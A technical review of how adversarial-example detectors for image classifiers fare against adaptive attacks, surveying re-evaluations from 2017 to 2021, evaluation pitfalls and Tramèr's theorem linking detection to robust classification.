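An AUROC of 0.99 on ImageNet shows that the detector separates clean photographs from images made by the attacks used in the test. This has some practical value, because someone who runs a standard downloaded attack without knowing about the detector would probably set it off, if the operator can accept a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

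Changes that standard attacks don't produce may be much harder to detect. These attacks push the loss as high as they can, which can leave a much stronger trace than is needed to cause a wrong label. This would also explain how RADAR could score slightly higher at a larger budget. The only figures in this group that come from a search against both the detector and the classifier are the AUROC of 0.64 for gradient directions on ImageNet and the 84% to 90% accuracy for prime quantization on small pictures. In both cases, the designers chose the attack.

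## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Detectors tend to fail when someone other than their designers chooses the attack. In re-evaluations published in 2017, 2020 and 2021, attacks got past almost every image detector tested, mostly with changes too small to see. Nearly all the tests used handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Two used ImageNet, and in both the detector stopped almost nothing.

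Some researchers make the opposite complaint, that the standard attack exaggerates the danger because it is so easy to detect. But in their own measurements, some other attacks get past the same detector about half the time.

### What the attacker knows

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack, much as a model tuned on its test data needs new test data.

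Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three attackers by their knowledge of the detector:

- The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the classifier alone. This is a fixed attack.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the designers trained it, but doesn't have its weights. This attacker trains a copy and attacks that.
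- The perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector.

### Two aims in one search

Against a classifier alone, the attacker raises the loss and stays within the budget. PGD can do this because pulling a picture back inside the budget is easy. A detector adds a second condition, that the suspicion score s(x′) stays below the threshold, and there is no easy way to pull a picture back into the set of unflagged images. The usual workaround puts both aims into one sum:

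maximise L(θ, x′, y) − λ × s(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts compared with fooling the classifier. This search can fail even when a suitable picture exists, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Suppose the detector flags every score above 0. The search might lower the score from 2 to −10 while the classifier still labels the picture "panda". The weighted sum that the search maximises has risen by 12λ, but the attack has failed because it used its perturbation budget to keep lowering a score that was already below the threshold. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. A different λ might help, but the attacker has to find it, and a value that works early in the search may not work later.

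Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, has no λ. At each step the attacker checks whether the classifier still classifies the image correctly. If it does, the step only raises the classifier's loss, and if not, the step only lowers the suspicion score.

These steps can cancel out, because the change that produces a wrong label is often the change that the detector looks for. The second remedy, orthogonal projection, removes from each step the part that would affect the other aim. Let a be the gradient of the classifier's loss and b the gradient of the suspicion score. When the attacker still needs a wrong label, the step is:

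a − (a·b / b·b) b

For example, a picture with two pixel values might have a loss gradient a = (3, 4) and a suspicion gradient b = (5, 0). Raising either value raises the loss, but raising the first also raises suspicion. The formula subtracts (15/25) × (5, 0) = (3, 0) from a and leaves (0, 4), so the attacker changes only the second value. For a small step, this raises the loss and barely changes the suspicion score. Once the label is wrong, the attacker swaps the roles of a and b to lower suspicion with little effect on the loss.

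If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projection leaves nothing. That should be rare in a full-size ImageNet picture, which gives the attacker so many values to change. (The formula that Bryniarski and colleagues print, read in the usual notation, gives a step parallel to a, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* repeats it. Their explanation describes the version above.)

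### When the gradient leads nowhere

All of this needs a usable gradient. Gradient masking means that adversarial examples still exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Detectors often mask gradients unintentionally, because they round numbers, look up nearest neighbours, add random noise or take votes among decision trees.

Attackers have standard ways around defences that make gradients hard to use. If one step of the defence blocks the gradient, they run the real defence forwards and substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, they average the gradient over many random draws. They can also ignore gradients and use a black-box attack.

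*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case. The defence keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network, so that tiny changes to the picture change the output abruptly. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The defence had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

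### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, taken from seven papers, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Their attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label, with no fixed limit on its size. They therefore report how much larger the change has to be when the attacker must also get past the detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker. The designers had often tested them only against weak attacks. One detector, a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% while flagging 28% of clean images.

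The next table shows four of the detectors. Dropout, in the last two rows, means switching off random parts of the network to see whether the answer changes.

| Signal | Data | Fixed Carlini–Wagner attacks caught | Mean ℓ2 change needed, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 and 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the picture | Digits | 98% | 2.05 and 2.31 |
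| Second network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 and 0.227 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 and 3.68 |
| Disagreement under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about five times larger, at 1.1 |

The adaptive attack succeeded every time against the first two detectors and 98% of the time against dropout. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.227 spread evenly over the image is about one brightness step per value, and a change of 1.1 is about five steps.

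To attack a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner treated it as one more class. Write d(x) for the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the picture. They gave the extra class this score:

(1 + d(x)) × highest score of any ordinary class

The combined function outputs the extra class if d(x) is positive and an ordinary class if d(x) is negative. An attacker who aims for an ordinary wrong class therefore has to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, and can run an existing attack on the combined function without modifying the attack.

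This failed against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the attacks. Stopping there would have made the detector appear to survive adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's signal, which is computed from probabilities that vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced the two aims. They switched to a loss averaged over many dropout settings, which pushes every randomised version of the network towards the same wrong label, and the attack's success rate rose to 98%.

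Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they didn't break completely. If both figures use the same pixel scale, the average change of 1.1 that their attack needed to evade it is more than twice the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10. So dropout would probably have stopped some attacks within that budget, although they aimed at a chosen wrong class, which takes a larger change than aiming at any wrong class.

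Hiding the detector's weights helped very little. On digits, a limited-knowledge attacker beat the extra-class detector 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attacker needed when there was no detector.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

In response to this kind of result, more designers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then found attacks on thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences that substantially lowered the claimed robustness of every one. Five of the thirteen could reject inputs, and one of those five handled speech.

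In 2019, Roth and colleagues published a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much the class scores change. They claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The test adds a measure of how easily noise changes the label to a measure of how confident the classifier is in that label. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as the label changes, so noise easily changes it back. The detector therefore catches the two attacks by different traits, and an adversarial image need not have either.

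Tramèr and colleagues therefore copied a clean image. They picked an ordinary photograph x_t from another class and searched for a change that gives the attacked picture the same class scores:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

Here z(x) is the list of class scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught it only 17% of the time. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector never caught it.

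The same idea works at any layer. If an attacked picture has the same features as a clean photograph, anything a detector computes from those features will also be the same. On CIFAR-10 this method beat a second defence, a generative classifier with a rejection step, on every image at 8/255. It should also be a threat to the Mahalanobis detector, which only measures distances between features. A different attack would be needed against a detector that compares features with pixels, as prime quantization does, because the attacked picture's pixels would still resemble the original photograph.

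The ImageNet result concerns the detector from Hu and colleagues, which combines a noise test with a gradient test. They had tried an adaptive attack that summed four losses, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four.

Their own attack was much simpler:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD to get a picture that the classifier confidently mislabels.
2. Mix that picture with the original. Every mixture stays within the budget, because it lies between two pictures that do.
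3. Search for a mixture that withstands noise but still lies close enough to the boundary between classes to pass the gradient test.
4. If there is none, start again with a new PGD picture.

The attack does not compute a gradient through the detector. Within the budget the designers chose, it reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

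A detector that Yin and colleagues trained adversarially did better than the others and kept part of its claimed robustness.

### Four detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their two remedies on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- Trapdoor plants patterns during training that lure attacks into leaving a recognisable trace.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
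- SID compares the classifier with a twin that sees a transformed version of the picture.
- SPAM uses statistics of neighbouring pixels, borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images.

The next table gives attack success rates with the detectors set to a 5% false positive rate. An attack succeeded only if it avoided detection and produced one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label.

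| Detector | Data | Success in the original evaluation | Selective, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| SPAM | ImageNet | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

The selective attack sometimes works better than orthogonal projection. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, it succeeded more than twice as often. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against using their method blindly on new detectors, and this result is a good reason to run both attacks.

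Trapdoor's measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* gives it a robust accuracy of 49.5% at 50% false positives, which matches the result under the selective attack. Under the orthogonal attack at the same budget, Trapdoor stops only 7% of attempts. Both attacks come from the same paper, so reporting only the selective attack, the weaker of the two, overstates Trapdoor's robustness.

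A detector that flagged images at random, with a false positive rate of 50%, would miss half the attacks. Against SPAM at the same false positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeds 54% of the time at a budget of 0.01 and 62% at 8/255, so the detector does slightly worse than chance.

These breaks are easier to trust than claims of robustness, because anyone with the defence can check whether an attacked image fools it. The designers of Trapdoor and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the attacked images evaded their detectors, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study accepted its findings.

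### What the ImageNet results add

The ImageNet evidence from outside researchers covers two detectors, SPAM and one from Hu and colleagues. The attack on SPAM is especially relevant because it reached 98.8% success with a budget of 0.01. That is about 2.5 brightness steps on the 0–255 scale, well within the 4 steps (4/255) that RobustBench allows.

A weakness of this result is that it is less direct than an attack on the designers' own detector. The designers' code was in another programming language and their detector gave no useful gradients, so Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a small neural network on top of the same pixel statistics. They didn't test the designers' richer set of statistics because, they argue, it follows the same principle and adds little, which is plausible.

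All the other breaks of image detectors in these three studies were on digits or CIFAR-10. The first stage of one of the ten detectors in the 2017 study was claimed to catch 80% of attacks on ImageNet without any false positives. Carlini and Wagner tested this stage only on small images. It caught 62% of attacks on digits, with 37% false positives, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false positives. These results cast doubt on the ImageNet figure, but they don't measure how well the stage works on ImageNet.

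A successful attack on a detector on CIFAR-10 shows that adversarial images can be made without the signal it looks for. It would be surprising if that signal became unavoidable on ImageNet, where the attacker has far more pixel values to change and far more wrong labels to choose from. The detection rate could still differ, because a detector that reads neighbouring pixels has more data to use in a large photograph. SPAM's designers made this argument for testing on ImageNet, but their detector failed there too.

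Results on digits are the least informative. One detector in the 2017 study relied on fine image components that seemed stronger in adversarial digits than in clean ones. This difference arose because attacks left faint marks on the digits' black borders, and it vanished on CIFAR-10. Another detector flagged images in sparsely populated regions of feature space, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked image fell in a denser region than the original 80% of the time.

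### Newer detectors and their own tests

EPS-AD and BEYOND date from 2023 and 2024, so none of the three re-evaluations covers them. EPS-AD's high ImageNet scores come only from fixed attacks. Both designs use random changes and a second large network, so an adaptive attack takes a lot of compute. But an attacker could in principle average gradients over the noise or the random crops.

Designers now commonly test their detectors against attackers who know about them. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a way to keep a detector when its classifier is replaced. It tests the method with four attacks that target the classifier and the detector together, on small photographs from CIFAR-10, STL-10 and a house-number dataset. Over all conditions, the transferred detector had a higher AUROC than one trained from scratch for the new classifier. That supports reusing detectors, but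 the comparison doesn't show that either one is hard to evade.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), by the same two researchers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far, describes a different detector. A vision-language model scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and the detector checks for an unusual pattern in the image's scores across many general prompts. In the main threat model, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but attacks only its class scores. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call this white-box access, but the attacks are still fixed attacks. They study detector-aware attacks as an additional test. They use CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

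Neither detector was tried on full-size ImageNet, so an ImageNet operator can't learn much from these tests. The detectors' designers also chose the attacks, as did the designers of gradient directions and prime quantization. The 2020 study gives reason to be cautious about such tests, because most of the thirteen defences it examined had already passed one.

### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

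Some critics think AutoAttack is too strong to be realistic. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that at 8/255 it alters images so much that even a simple detector catches nearly all of them. They also argue that the attack becomes easier to detect at higher resolution, which would make robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 a poor guide to practice.

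Their detector uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture by how much fine and coarse pattern it contains. One version reads the picture itself, and the other reads the classifier's feature maps, which are grids of numbers from its inner layers. A random forest or a logistic regression then decides whether the picture is adversarial. They measure attack success under detection:

success under detection = success against the classifier × miss rate

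They tested an undefended WideResNet on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. The next table shows how the random forest did at 128 pixels. Lorenz and colleagues don't report false positives, but their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) and miss rates imply them if the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images:

FPR = 2 × TPR / F1 − 1 − TPR

| AutoAttack budget | Missed, reading the picture | False positives | Missed, reading feature maps | False positives |
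|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 33% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 4/255 | 17.0% | 46% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 47% | 1.0% | 21% |
| 1/255 | 47.3% | 50% | 6.7% | 38% |

The detector that reads feature maps catches almost every AutoAttack image at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255, and it wrongly flags about 7% of clean images. The detector that reads only the picture misses almost no attacked images at 8/255, but it wrongly flags a third of clean images.

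The evidence on whether detection improves with image resolution is mixed. When image size increases from 32 to 128 pixels, with perturbations of 8/255, the F1 score of the random forest that uses the images themselves rises from 79.8 to 85.5. The score of the version that uses feature maps falls from 99.7 to 98.2, and from 94.3 to 90.0 with perturbations of 2/255. On photographs of faces, both versions improve clearly with size. All the images tested are smaller than the usual 224 × 224 input.

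But a detector that catches AutoAttack's images can still miss those made by other attacks. In the same experiments, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both search for very small changes, fooled the undefended classifier on every ImageNet picture. Neither attack used any knowledge of the detector, yet at 128 pixels the detector based on feature maps missed 47% of the DeepFool images and 53% of the Carlini–Wagner images, about as many as guessing would miss.

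An attacker could also use AutoAttack at a lower strength. Every change of 1/255 is within a budget of 4/255, and at 1/255 AutoAttack still fooled the classifier on at least 99.6% of ImageNet images at all three sizes. At that strength, even the better detector flags 38% of clean images at 128 pixels. That detector was probably also trained on attacks of the same strength, which a real defender couldn't count on.

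Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A detector that catches most AutoAttack examples fits that description. Lorenz and colleagues are right that robust accuracy is a poor guide to how a system with a detector would fare against someone who runs AutoAttack unchanged. But the classifier is no more robust just because AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect.

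*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, cites this criticism as one reason to measure robustness with the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead of AutoAttack. The other reason is that AutoAttack pushes nearly all ordinary models below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. That is a fair reason to use weaker attacks, but the low scores don't indicate a fault in AutoAttack, because those models have almost no robustness. In two of the study's training set-ups, robustness improved under the weaker attacks and stayed the same under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

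If AutoAttack at 8/255 is unusually easy to detect, a high score against it is weak evidence that a detector works. Detectors therefore need outside adaptive attacks even more than the classifiers ranked by Croce and colleagues, who invite such attacks so that designers don't just adapt to AutoAttack.

### Signs of a weak test

A reader can often spot a failed evaluation without running any code. Most of these examples come from the 2020 study, and some concern defences without a detector, but the same mistakes occur in both:

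1. The attack doesn't get stronger as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The designers of one ensemble reported nearly 40% accuracy there. An unstable logarithm in their code had spoiled the gradients, and once Tramèr and colleagues removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. A detector might rightly flag a grey picture, so the equivalent check is a budget of 1, at which the attacker can swap in a clean photograph of something else. The detector should then miss nearly everything.
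2. The attack takes too few steps. The designers of another ensemble used ten, and reported a higher robust accuracy than adversarial training achieves. Evaluators should add steps until the result stops changing, and start from several random points, which can lower accuracy by ten points or more.
3. A weaker attack beats a stronger one. AutoAttack's warning flag looks for one case of this, and a single step that works better than many is another. Something is then probably blocking the gradient. Two versions of PGD that normally differ by a few points should also roughly agree. In the original tests of the detector from Hu and colleagues, one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other over 32%. The designers' version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient.
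4. The adaptive attack does little better than the fixed one. A defence that blends each picture with others had 63.4% accuracy against an attacker unaware of it and about 57% against its designers' adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the gradient, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.
5. Nobody attacked the detector's own score. An attack may instead penalise something that merely seems related, such as the distance from the original features. A good attack loss rises only when the picture gets closer to fooling the classifier and passing the detector. If the best possible value of the loss can still leave the picture flagged, then more steps won't fix the test.

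## Putting detection and robust training on one scale

Attacking a detector properly takes skill and time, and outside researchers have done it for only two detectors on ImageNet. A theorem by Tramèr gives a much quicker check. Anyone with a detector that resists changes of size ε can turn it into a classifier that resists changes of size ε/2 equally well, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. A detection result at 8/255 should therefore be compared with a classification result at 4/255.

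Tramèr illustrates the idea with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defence B can refuse images, and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. The theorem makes these two claims equivalent, apart from computing time. The claim for A is easier to doubt, because the best comparable classifier at the time reached about 79%, while B has no such baseline.

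### From a detector to a classifier

Let f be the whole defence, which answers each picture with a label or a refusal, ⊥. Let x̂ be the picture it receives, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from the original x. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run f on x̂. If f gives a label, return it.
2. If f refuses, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f does not refuse. Call it x′ and return f(x′).
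3. If f refuses all of them, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose f is robust on a photograph x. By definition, f gives x its correct label y and answers either y or ⊥ for every picture within ε of x. Since x̂ is well within ε of x, any label f gives it must be y.

If f refuses x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may come across a different picture first, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that picture can be:

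‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and f outputs only y or ⊥ on such inputs. Since f did not reject x′, it outputs y.

The new classifier is therefore correct on every photograph where f was robust, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as f's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high as f's, because it gives the same label as f whenever f gives one.

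Suppose f is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of a panda, and an attacker changes the photograph by four brightness steps. If f rejects the changed photograph, the classifier built from f searches the images within four steps of it. These are all within eight steps of the original, so f either rejects them or labels them "panda".

The search makes the classifier impractical. Each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 picture can take nine values within four steps of its original value, so the number of candidate pictures has more than 143,000 digits. A gradient search would be much faster, but the guarantee would no longer hold because the search could miss the accepted pictures.

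Even a rough search could help test a detector. If the search returns a wrong label for a photograph that f labels correctly when clean, then x′ is an adversarial example within ε that the detector missed.

### The link to error-correcting codes

Engineers have long known a similar result about sending messages over a noisy line. If the sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because flipping one or two bits of a valid message never produces the other.

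It can correct only one flipped bit. A receiver who gets 010 and knows that at most one bit has flipped can choose the nearest valid message, 000. If two bits may have flipped, 010 could also have come from 111.

In Tramèr's analogy, clean photographs are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the noise. If f is robust at ε on both a panda photograph and a gibbon photograph, the two must be more than ε apart, because f has to accept each one under its own label. The regions of radius ε/2 around them therefore don't overlap, so if an attacker changes one of the two photographs by at most ε/2, the result can't also be within ε/2 of the other.

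### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier with a given robust accuracy at ε/2 yields a detector whose robust accuracy with detection at ε is at least as high. The detector runs the classifier on an input picture x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for a picture that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it refuses x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

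The proof uses the picture halfway between x and x̂. If x̂ is at most ε from x, the halfway picture is at most ε/2 from each of them. A classifier that is robust on x gives the halfway picture the correct label. If it gives x̂ a wrong label, the search around x̂ can find the halfway picture, and the detector refuses. (Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point to exist. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms always provide one.)

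The detector has lower clean accuracy than the classifier it is built from, because it labels a clean photograph correctly only if the classifier is robust on it, and refuses or mislabels the rest. Salman's ResNet-50 has 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% robust accuracy at 4/255. The detector built from it would have 34.96% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, but its clean accuracy would also be 34.96%. It would refuse 29% of all clean photographs even though the network labels them correctly.

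For comparison, Singh and colleagues list a ResNet-50 trained for a perturbation budget of 8/255, with 54.9% clean accuracy and 19.7% robust accuracy at that budget. Refusing images would therefore raise robust accuracy by about 15 percentage points and lower clean accuracy by about 20.

A detector that kept an ordinary ResNet-50's 76% clean accuracy and had 35% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 would be much more useful. But the forward theorem preserves clean accuracy, so this detector would imply a classifier with 76% clean and 35% robust accuracy at 4/255. The most accurate robust ResNet-50 that Singh and colleagues list has similar robust accuracy (35.54%) but only 67.44% clean accuracy. The check should therefore cover both clean and robust accuracy.

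Some known limits on robust classifiers also apply to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain artificial tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. By the theorem, any detector with the same clean accuracy must have equally low robust accuracy at 2ε. (Tramèr prints ε/2, but that doesn't follow from his theorem.) Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute don't apply to detectors, because the classifier that the theorem builds from a detector can be slow.

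### How much the option to refuse should help

A detector should score higher than a robust classifier at the same budget, because its task is easier. Singh and colleagues' tests of one network at several budgets give an idea of how much higher. The network is a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained at 4/255 on 224 × 224 images, and the figures are its accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Budget | Tested at 224 × 224 (%) | Tested at 288 × 288 (%) |
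|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| 2/255 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| 4/255 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| 6/255 | 43.8 | 44.5 |
| 8/255 | 30.4 | 29.8 |

The network classifies 66.9% of images correctly under adversarial perturbations of size 2/255 and 56.1% at 4/255. The converse theorem converts it into a detector with 66.9% robust accuracy at 4/255, a gain of about 11 points. At 8/255, the gain would be about 26 points, from 30.4% to 56.1%. Clean accuracy would fall from 75.9% to 66.9% with the detector for 4/255 and to 56.1% with the one for 8/255.

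A detector score of 75% at 4/255 would be suspicious, because it implies a classifier that scores 75% at 2/255. A detector score of 65% at 4/255 is also higher than the best ConvNeXt-B's score at that budget, but that alone does not make it suspicious.

### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. He took each detector's reported robust accuracy with detection, or worked out a lower bound from its error rates, and compared it with the robust accuracy of a leading classifier at half the perturbation budget. The results for 12 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art, though none of the detection papers claimed such an advance.

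One of the CIFAR-10 detectors, by Miller and colleagues, had a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr compares such cases to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives for claimed mathematical breakthroughs: the method seems to prove something much stronger, which the authors never mention.

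The five detectors with ImageNet results are feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues), the detector that combines noise and gradient tests (which Tramèr lists under Yu instead of Hu), and the detectors from Ma and Liu (2019), Jha and colleagues (2019), and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017).

| Detector | Norm and budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε | Baseline classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
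| Xu and colleagues | ℓ2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues | ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Four of the five are above the baseline, Yu's by only two points. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim stands out because it implies a classifier with 76% robust accuracy at 5/255, about the same as the clean accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50.

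A claim can pass the check and still be false. Only the detectors from Jha and colleagues and from Roth and colleagues did not imply a record. Roth's implied an accuracy of at least 66% on CIFAR-10, against a baseline of 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already found an attack that it never caught. Even Yu's figure of 7% on ImageNet was too high, since an attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced that detector's accuracy to below 1%.

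### The same claims against newer networks

For the ImageNet baselines, Tramèr used PGD to test adversarially trained networks from 2019. Robust networks have improved a lot since then, so some of the claims now look less surprising.

The Hendrycks and Gimpel claim is still too high to fit the results from robust training. *VanillaBench* gives 62.12% as the highest ImageNet result on RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024. That figure is for 4/255, an easier test than 5/255, and it may be about two points too high. The ConvNeXt-B above would score between 44% and 56% at 5/255, probably about 50%. ViT-g, from Wang, Li and colleagues, reaches 71.0% at 4/255 and can only score lower at 5/255. The detector's 76% is higher than all of these, and reaching it in 2017 would have required far better robustness than anyone had achieved by then.

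Ma and Liu's claim of 68% at 2/255, by contrast, no longer implies a classifier beyond the state of the art. It implies a classifier with 68% at 1/255, which was 13 points above the 2019 baseline. But the ConvNeXt-B tested at 288 × 288 already reaches 68.6% at 2/255, and its accuracy at the smaller budget of 1/255 can't be lower. At 224 × 224, the pattern in the table suggests about 71% or 72% at 1/255.

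It could still be surprising for an older or smaller network. To find out, one could train a network robustly at a budget of about 1/255, using the same architecture and training data as the classifier that the detector protects, and run AutoAttack on it at 1/255. Training at 4/255 gives up clean accuracy for protection against larger perturbations than this test uses, so results from networks trained that way probably understate what is possible. If the new network reached 68%, the detector's claim would imply nothing new about that architecture, but if it reached only 58%, the claim would still need explaining.

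Jha and colleagues claimed 30%, also at 2/255, which is below even the old baseline. That figure is not suspiciously high, but an undefended classifier would normally have much higher clean accuracy, so the detector either misses many attacks or refuses many clean images.

Feature squeezing's 67% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 implies 67% at 0.5. ViT-g reaches 70.4% at a budget of 2, four times as large. Its images are bigger, which makes a fixed ℓ2 budget weaker, but adjusting for their size would raise the required budget only from 0.5 to 0.75. ViT-g therefore meets the implied standard easily, although it uses a huge amount of extra data. Singh and colleagues report that a ViT-B with a convolutional stem, trained on ImageNet alone, has 56.3% accuracy at a budget of 2 and 76.3% on clean images. Its accuracy at 0.5 lies between those figures, and a direct test would show whether it reaches 67%.

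Yu's claim is harder to update because Singh and colleagues report no results at 13/255, which is half of 26/255. The best result they list at 8/255 is 33.2%, from a ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned for that budget. The comparison is unnecessary anyway, because an attack on the detector succeeded.

### Could a slow classifier be better?

The main objection to the argument is that the implied classifier is extremely slow. Ordinary classifiers have modest robust accuracy at these budgets, but researchers have never been able to run one that searches every nearby image. Such a classifier might be much more robust, in which case a strong detector would not be suspicious.

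Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether extra computation alone can make a classifier much more robust. Human vision already suggests that a robust classifier exists, but the theorem also gives a specific method for building one from a detector that has already been trained, without more data.

Tramèr gives two reasons to doubt that more computation would make classifiers more robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that in one artificial task a robust classifier needs more training data than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. They also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The network's errors under attack then occur on new images, so a shortage of data seems a more likely cause than a shortage of computation. However, theorists have constructed artificial tasks in which only slow classifiers can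 be robust, though Tramèr considers these tasks unlike classifying natural photographs.

The evidence from ImageNet is more mixed. When Singh and colleagues extended training from 50 epochs to 300, robust accuracy rose from 47.5% to 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T and from 44.0% to 48.1% for ViT-S, both with convolutional stems. So more computation on the same data does help. But Wang, Li and colleagues found that training the larger ViT-L for longer on ImageNet alone gave diminishing gains, whereas more data did help.

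The recipe also does all its extra computation after training, when it classifies a picture. Testing the ConvNeXt-B at 256 × 256 instead of 224 × 224 is a mild form of this, and adds 1.2 points at 4/255. None of these gains is close to the 14 points between the best RobustBench entry and the claim by Hendrycks and Gimpel. An exhaustive search might still do much better, so the theorem can't prove that a detector's result is wrong. It does show that if the result is right, a very robust classifier also exists.

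### Results that the theorem does not fit

The theorem is about worst cases, but many detection papers report results only for fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case, which goes further than some designers intended, including Xu and colleagues. Their 67% for feature squeezing could be correct for the attacks they ran. The check shows only how much more the figure would imply if it applied to every attack within the budget.

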